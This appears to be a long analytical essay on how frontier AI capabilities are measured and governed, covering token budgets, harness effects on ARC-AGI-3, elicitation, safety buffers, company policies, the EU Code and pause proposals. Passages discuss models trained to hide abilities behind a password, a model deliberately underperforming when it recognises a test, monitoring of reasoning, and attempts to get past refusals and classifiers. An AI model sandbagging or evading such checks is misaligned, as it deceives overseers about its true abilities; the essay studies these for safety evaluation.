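So a typical test understates some abilities a good deal and others hardly at all. Testers already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, which gives models no tools, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The mathematics figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems. Those problems are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

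On every benchmark except HealthBench, newer models tended to score higher at the largest token budget. That could happen even if every model gained equally from extra tokens, so the researchers also measured how steeply each model's score rose once it had begun to solve tasks. They compared the order of these slopes with the order of release using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in which the newer model had the steeper slope minus the share in which the older one did. A value of 1 means every newer model had a steeper slope than every older one.

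τ was 0.94 for AISI's narrow cyber tasks, with ten models. It was 0.60 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for the other three. With six models, 0.60 means that 12 of the 15 pairs were in the expected order, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 7% of the time. The evidence that newer models make better use of large budgets is strong for the cyber tasks, suggestive for TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and absent for the rest. AISI states the finding more generally than this evidence supports, though it adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

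The newer models' gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and from solving the same tasks more consistently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total budget. On all five benchmarks in the main experiment, splitting the budget tended to help newer models less than older ones. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who relies on many short attempts, which worked well for older models, could therefore miss what a newer model can do in a single long run.

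Long runs have limits too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated solutions to open-ended tasks with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually a long run did worse than separate attempts using the same total number of tokens. People in past contests improved at an increasing rate. Which approach works better depends on the task and the model, so a careful tester has to try both long runs and separate attempts.

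### One model, two scores on the same day

A large budget helps little if the scaffold discards the model's work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with another harness, called the Provider Adapter.

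A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the Standard harness, a model that has worked out how a door opens but hasn't written it down may have to work it out again.

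The higher score didn't come from more computation. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $19,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. A tester who kept the Standard harness and only raised the effort setting to maximum would have seriously underestimated the model.

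In the notation used earlier, the two scores are values of C(m, s) for the same m and different s, so neither alone is Astra's ability. The Standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness. For safety, the higher score matters more, provided that customers can use the same memory features. But the higher score is a poor measure of Astra's limit, because a model that has solved almost every game might also solve much harder ones.

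Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The missing comparison is Sol with better memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. If the tripling holds for the games behind the 7.8%, the four combinations look like this:

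| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total increase is 92 points. Changing the harness adds 37 points if the model is changed first, but only about 16 if the harness is changed first. The harness therefore accounts for roughly a sixth to two fifths of the increase, and most of the rest is real progress between the models. Better memory helped Astra more than it helped Sol, at least in points.

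### How much remains after post-training

In 2024 METR tried to measure how much more ability a tester can draw out of a model after its developer has finished post-training. It built 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and difficult questions, and ran several versions of GPT-4 on them. The pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% in the same kind of scaffold. This 26-point gain (before rounding) was about as large as that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

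METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools and better instructions, and by training a second model on almost 9,000 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose by only another 8 points, to 38%. Both scores had a margin of about 6 points either way, and the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

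Both numbers are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, which probably makes OpenAI's contribution look too large. It also lacked full access to the weights, so someone with full access might have gained more than 8 points. The more serious problem today is that METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, whereas the models AISI tested in 2026 were still solving new tasks with a hundred times as many. METR's result is good evidence about GPT-4 but a poor guide to models that can work productively for much longer.

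METR also tested the same model with two publicly available scaffolds, including a version of AutoGPT. The model did noticeably worse with both than with METR's simplest scaffold, another case of a poorly suited scaffold lowering a score.

METR could not say how much of GPT-4's ability it had missed, because nobody knew the true total. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability fine-tuning recovered. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover all of it.

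This is encouraging for testers who can fine-tune a model, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out limits to such experiments. In them, researchers hid the abilities themselves, and fine-tuning may not work as well on a model that underperforms for some other reason. The experiments also can't show whether fine-tuning would reveal something nobody has ever got a model to do, because researchers can't build a version that does it only when given a password.

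### When a score is too high

Tests can also make a model look more useful than it is. In a randomised trial with models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those who had help from the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who did not. A written biology test measures whether the model gives the right answer, but a person in the laboratory also has to ask the right question, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the procedure by hand, and can fail at any of these steps.

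The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models. With two groups of roughly equal size, the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 better, so help from a model might have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The result is also specific to the trial's setup. More capable models or more experienced users might have done better, and the leading models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than those tested.

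The large-budget experiments also overstate ability in a less obvious way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised the success rate by 9 points when the model got no feedback, and by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct. Like the gains from repeated attempts described earlier, these gains are realistic only where a correct answer is easy to check.

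Marking errors can make scores too low. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o mini, to mark the academic questions, and checked a sample of its decisions with two stronger models. In that sample, it wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones.

### What a test can support

To make a safety decision, a developer needs an upper limit on what a model can do, but a test by itself gives only a lower limit. Redwood Research describes an argument that could be used to estimate the upper limit from test results. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as how many hidden security flaws a model might insert into the company's code each month. It then builds a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate how much harm the model could do in real use. The estimate can fail if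 the task is too different from the real one or if the testers did not get the model to perform at its best.

Test results indicate what users could do with a model only if the setup stays fixed, because testers chosen to represent a known group of users can't represent everyone who might invent a better scaffold next year. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least repeat the test when conditions change. If it has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model when the new result is worse.

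The testers also have to be at least as good at using the model as the people they represent. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than those terrorists, so if the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. A developer would learn much less from the same team about what a government's intelligence agency could do.

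Fine-tuning a model before testing it makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability, if the training tasks resemble the test tasks and doing badly in training lowers the model's reward. Both conditions can fail. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing, an ability that matters in only one of the test tasks may get no training. Human demonstrations may also teach the model a worse method than the one it would have found for itself. Redwood Research notes that in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, the agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the humans might well have made them worse. A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognised that it was being tested, and evaluators could not tell this from a low score alone.

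A curve of score against budget helps because it shows whether the tester stopped too early. Suppose two models each score 46% with 50 million tokens. At 25 million, one scored 40% and the other 45.9%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the growth that remains at the end of a test as

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. It is about 20 for the first model and 0.3 for the second. The paper treats anything below 1 as weak growth. A single score would make the two models look the same, although the first could probably do much more with a larger budget. In the actual experiments, all six models were still above this threshold on TerminalBench when their tokens ran out, and so were all ten on the narrow cyber tasks. Those scores are lower bounds.

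A flat curve is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because Sonnet couldn't get much further while Mythos had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also level off because the scaffold manages the model's memory badly or a time limit ends the run. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a different scaffold can raise the score of a model already working at maximum effort. A flat curve therefore supports a claim only about that model in that scaffold, and testers who want to claim more have to measure the curve again with a different scaffold.

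Few published results let readers make these distinctions. The researchers checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 did not state a token limit. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks. It also hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

Curves can also show the cost per success, which Irregular proposes calculating by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce one success, 100 at $10 produce ten, and 100 at $40 produce sixteen. The cost per success is then $200, $100 and $250, respectively. Attempts at $10 are the most economical, but the model may solve some tasks only at $40, so a tester who stops at $10 could miss the most dangerous ability.

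## Whether safety margins, repeated tests or common limits can keep up

A test result holds only for the setup that produced it, so a developer needs a rule for what to do as the setup and the model change. The developer can act while the model still seems some distance from danger, test again whenever something changes, or agree with competitors to stop at a fixed point. Companies and governments have tried or proposed all three. In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its own rules to a model it thought might be too dangerous for its existing controls.

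### The buffer in Anthropic's first policy

A safety margin is the gap between the ability level at which a developer acts and the level at which it expects harm. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary document that set out the protections required at each level of ability, set a target margin of 6x between the warning from its tests and the dangerous level. Staff would repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation needed to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. If a model set off the warning before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

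Suppose the warning comes at an effective compute of T and the danger begins at 6T. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below T and keeps training until the next test, just below 4T. That second test triggers the warning while the model's effective compute is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

The model that passed just below T could also improve without further training, by getting new tools with a compute-equivalent gain of 20, roughly Toolformer's gain on facts and arithmetic by one estimate. On the tasks where the tools help, it would then perform like a model trained with nearly 20T, more than three times the danger level. A training run to that level would have triggered tests at about 4T and 16T, and the first would have stopped it. Adding tools triggers neither test because it involves no new training run. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through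 a measure such as cross-entropy loss, which doesn't change when a model gets a tool or a scaffold.

Anthropic had partly foreseen this. It also committed to test every three months, regardless of changes in effective compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It would treat a model as dangerous if the best post-training techniques known at the time could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. Toolformer's fine-tuning cost about 0.1%, so testers who knew of the technique should have included it. A technique that appeared between two tests, however, could go untested for up to three months. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and review existing customers.

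The arithmetic gives a general condition. If effective compute can grow by a factor I between tests, and new enhancements can add a factor E in the same period, the buffer B must satisfy

B ≥ I × E.

With B = 6 and I = 4, the largest enhancement the policy could absorb was 1.5. Steady improvement might just have fitted within the buffer. At the rough rate of threefold a year mentioned earlier, enhancements add a factor of 1.32 in three months, and 4 × 1.32 is 5.3. A sudden gain of 5, which was ordinary in Davidson and colleagues' review, would need a buffer of 20, not 6, and a gain of 20 would need a buffer of 80.

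Large buffers require developers to act early. If the computation behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a developer with a buffer of 6 has to act about 1.1 years before it expects harm, and one with a buffer of 80 has to act about 2.7 years before. A company with competitors is unlikely to act that early, especially when nobody can say whether the enhancement it is guarding against will ever arrive. A buffer of 80 would also often be far too cautious, because the gains in that review applied to particular tasks, most of which had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

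### What Anthropic requires of itself now

Anthropic gave up the 6x buffer in October 2024 because, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. The same revision allowed six months of accumulated enhancements between full assessments instead of three, because frequent deadlines had pushed staff into running tests instead of improving them. Both reasons are sensible, but lengthening the interval increased the need for a buffer. Over six months, threefold annual growth adds a factor of 1.73, and 4 × 1.73 is 6.9, so the old buffer would no longer have covered even steady progress.

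Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of using a fixed compute interval and a numerical buffer. The report covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed. If an internal model significantly raises the risk of sabotage or of automated AI research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this.

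Under these triggers, Anthropic might decide that giving an existing model a new tool or a much larger token budget does not count as releasing a more capable model. The next scheduled report could then be six months away, whereas the 2023 policy would have required a test within three months. Anthropic may well test sooner, but the newer policy doesn't require it to.

The commitment to pause has also become narrower. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. It argues that if careful companies stop alone, the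 least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That defence is a fair account of the past, but a buffer is useful only if the developer acts when the model reaches it. Under the new policy, Anthropic decides case by case whether to act, based partly on what it knows about its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies.

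### Tests triggered by a change of setup

If no practical safety margin is large enough to cover a sudden enhancement, the alternative is to test again when the enhancement arrives. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, contains the fullest version of this rule. Companies may sign the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

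The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Signatories choose a margin suited to each risk, and must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. These allowances cover the main sources of error, but a company can still decide that a small margin is enough.

The Code is more demanding on elicitation. Testers must adjust the computation, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tune the model where necessary, so that they draw out its abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. They must also match the setups they expect customers to use. But a company can only match the setups it knows about, and much of what its customers build runs on the customers' own computers.

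Under the Code, each company also defines trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. The suggested triggers are based on time, training computation, stages of development, the range of users, the computation available at the time of use, and what the model has access to. A larger token budget or a new tool can therefore be a trigger on its own. If new tools, more computation or further post-training materially change the model's abilities, so that the company's case that the model is safe no longer holds, the company has to update its report to the EU's AI Office. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

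In the worked example, this rule would catch the 20x enhancement before release if the developer had added the tools itself. If a customer had added them, the developer would have to learn about them before it could retest. A large-budget run of AISI's cyber tasks costs a few thousand dollars, so money is not a major obstacle to retesting. Time is a bigger obstacle when a test depends on biologists or outside experts.

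Automation can help with some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by October the company had built a system that searches for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The goal was to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses. By its own assessment, Anthropic met the goal nearly three months early. It can run such a system after every change to the classifiers, which it could hardly do with hundreds of volunteers. But the system tests only one known safeguard, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to guard against.

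American state laws are less specific about changes to a model's setup. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer explains in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A company could reasonably conclude that a new scaffold doesn't modify the model, because the weights stay the same. For internal use, as described earlier, the laws of California, New York and Illinois largely let companies set their own safety standards.

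California's and New York's AI laws and the EU's AI Act depend heavily on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for these laws. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

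Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. They also note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. The median score for setting thresholds and risk tolerances was 17%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a pause.

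A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of choice. The scores apply to documents, though, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### OpenAI's thresholds and Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, classifies models by the capability thresholds they reach. In cybersecurity, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The level below is "High". GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution.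 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each later release, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

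| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding or decision | Work on hold | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of Astra's written reasoning wherever it acts as an agent |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many Astra workloads; training of models meant for release had already paused for two weeks | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
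| 28 August | Restarts the large run | Some smaller experimental runs | The new requirements for the large run are in place |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Stronger refusals, monitors that can stop a customer's task, advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers first |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring under the August rules uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had made them more urgent. In its announcement, OpenAI cites both the incident and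 the finding about Astra, so the pause can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

The length of the lag in controls depends on the starting date used. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads still did not meet the new requirements. Those workloads were on hold, so the shortfall caused more delay than risk for OpenAI. The large run restarted three weeks after the announcement, and the Critical designation came just under four weeks after the announcement.

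The more dangerous lag came before 6 August, because a threshold can trigger a response only once somebody tests for it. Astra must have had its abilities before the tests found them, and OpenAI has not said for how long. OpenAI acknowledges that until then it had mainly monitored internal use and the main training runs, and had not covered every run with tools.

The tests could measure little further improvement. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, some of which it might have seen in training. OpenAI therefore built a set of 20 more recently published flaws, and during that evaluation Astra also found two that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and the designation rested on all of these results. This was probably the best assessment anyone could have made in the time available, but it is hard for an outsider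 to repeat.

OpenAI can release a model it designates as Critical if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It announced Astra's designation and that judgement together. Its evidence included attempts to talk the model into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk is lower because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account checks, but the refusal rate alone would not justify release.

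In the industry's best-documented model line, OpenAI's, six months passed between the first High model and the finding that Astra might be Critical. The EU's Code and Anthropic's policy allow up to six months between regular reports. Both also have triggers for new models, which would probably have caught a release like Astra's. But a change that sets off no trigger could go unreported for six months, which may be long enough for a model line to rise a whole level.

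*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially saw no reason to follow OpenAI because it maintained that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

### A common limit on log-perplexity

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Pachocki's proposal of 22 November is meant to avoid this. Besides publishing OpenAI's loss figures, he asked the leading developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. None of them would cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitoring of written reasoning. The companies would then set another limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed the idea.

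A limit on loss is attractive because it applies early. A developer can measure loss during pretraining, before anyone has worked out how to bring out the model's abilities or put it in a scaffold. If Pachocki is right that new abilities mostly originate in pretraining, a limit there restricts the abilities any later tool could bring out, including tools nobody has invented. Buffers based on test scores and rules for retesting cannot restrict what future tools bring out.

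IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist did not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. He did not name the limit either. The range where he expects the next abilities might suggest a value just above 0.70, but any number is a guess about where the danger starts because nobody knows what will appear in that range.

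Even an agreed limit would be hard to verify. Companies normally want their loss to look low, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look high. If the limit applied to loss on computer code, a developer could train on less code, or leave the code until a later stage of training, and stay above the limit without making the model less capable in other ways. An inspector would need to see the training data as well as the score, and to decide when pretraining ends. Pachocki grants that new methods can blur the line between the stages.

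A larger problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that abilities can grow after pretraining with almost no change in loss, as they did between GPT-4o and o3. Companies that had reached the limit could still improve their products without breaking the agreement, by using their computers for reinforcement learning and larger token budgets and by building better scaffolds. The limit would then slow one source of progress and shift money and staff to the others.

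This is presumably why he wrote "perplexity and other measurements". A second limit could apply to performance on agreed tasks, measured with a large token budget and the best available scaffold. It would catch gains that don't show up in the loss, but testers would again never know whether they had elicited everything the model can do.

### A limit on speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes to control how fast AI advances. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, rules on pace agreed between democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety while export controls on chips stay in place. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and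 auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing the AI frontier. He considers stopping AI development infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might develop more advanced AI first.

Speed limits and fixed limits fail in different ways. The record on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so if testing a model and building its safeguards takes six months, developers' best models gain seven points before the safeguards are ready. A speed limit that halved this rate would reduce the gain to three and a half points but not eliminate it, and a sudden enhancement can add more than that in a day. A fixed limit gives developers as long as they need, but only if it is set below the level at which models become dangerous. A speed limit doesn't require anyone to know that level, which is an advantage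 if abilities appear at thresholds nobody can predict.

Amodei's first step would also provide independent evaluators with inside access, which Pachocki's plan lacks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators with that access could see training data, loss curves and unreleased models, so they could check a limit of either kind. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, but it still decides whom to invite, at least until a law changes that.

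On 30 November Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that Anthropic had slowed the development of its new models. Amodei described a six-week delay, planned until January, which the company would extend if it was not satisfied with its progress. He said that no known or suspected incident had prompted it. Dozens of employees had already moved to security, safeguards and alignment, and more than 100 others were to follow. At its current rate, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, so the delay's direct effect on the frontier is small. Moving staff may matter more, if it means that safeguards are ready before the models instead of after them.

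Mowshowitz doubts that any of this is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei's plan assumes careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is true, a modest slowdown would suffice. Mowshowitz accepts the assumption for today's systems but not for superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead, so that others will copy its safety practices, also encourages them to race. His earlier *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. A speed limit would have to cover internal models to have much effect, because the research that speeds up AI is done with them.

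### Whether a pause stores up a larger jump

Another objection to any rule that halts training is that a pause creates a hardware overhang, so it is safer to keep training. During a pause, factories go on making chips and researchers go on finding better methods. On this view, developers can use all of these gains at once when the pause ends, and the first new model is much further ahead of the last one than any model would have been without the pause. People then lose the chance to learn from the models that would have come in between.

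The possible size of the jump depends on what continues to grow during a pause. The table shows how much effective compute would have increased by the day the pause ends. It assumes that computation grows fivefold a year, as before, and that better methods add a threefold gain each year, an illustrative figure from Anthropic's policy.

| What happens during the pause | After one year | After two years |
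| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation grows fivefold a year, methods stand still | 5x | 25x |
| Computation grows twofold a year, methods stand still | 2x | 4x |
| Computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold | 15x | 225x |

The sudden increase after a two-year wait would be nearly three times the buffer of 80 that seemed impractical above in the worst case, and no larger than the increase Anthropic's first policy allowed between two tests in the mildest.

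The argument assumes that chip production will keep growing even though its largest customers can't train bigger models. That is partly plausible, because the same chips also run existing models for paying users. But companies buy many of them expecting to train something better, and fewer companies would do so if the pause looked likely to last. The argument also assumes that methods will keep improving. Christiano's version of a pause would stop algorithmic progress as well, which removes the last row of the table if anyone can enforce it.

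Even if all this holds, a pause doesn't make the eventual model stronger than it would have been without one, because the same chips and methods would have produced a comparable model by the same date or earlier. A company that stops for two years and then uses all its accumulated chips and methods at once returns at most to the old trend. It loses the series of intermediate models and gains two years in which the strongest model is weaker. The disagreement is therefore about whether safety research advances more through time or through access to stronger models. Waiting helps little if researchers need to study a model with a dangerous trait before they can find a remedy, but it helps a great deal if they mainly need to finish work they already understand, such as isolating test environments. OpenAI's August pause was for work they already understood, and the company kept training smaller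 models to check its new safeguards while the largest run was on hold.

The assumption that developers would use everything they had accumulated at once is the easiest to change. An agreement could end in stages, with developers raising effective compute by no more than fourfold at a time and testing after each step. A 25-fold accumulation would take three steps. Pachocki's successive limits could work this way if the companies set each one close enough to the last. Such an agreement would be hardest to maintain just after the first limit is lifted, when every company has idle capacity and suspects the others of using theirs.

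There is little direct evidence. The closest case may be OpenAI, whose loss fell steeply in 2026. According to gw, this followed two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. The overhang argument predicts such a fall after a delay, but gw's account is unconfirmed. The delay was also not a safety measure, so nobody had prepared a gradual restart.

The pauses that companies have made are too short for the argument to apply. At fivefold annual growth, computation increases by about 6% in two weeks and 20% in six. The fourfold increase that Anthropic once allowed between tests would take over ten months. A limit that lasted until somebody invented a successor to today's monitoring could easily run longer than that, and it would need terms for how training resumes as well as when.
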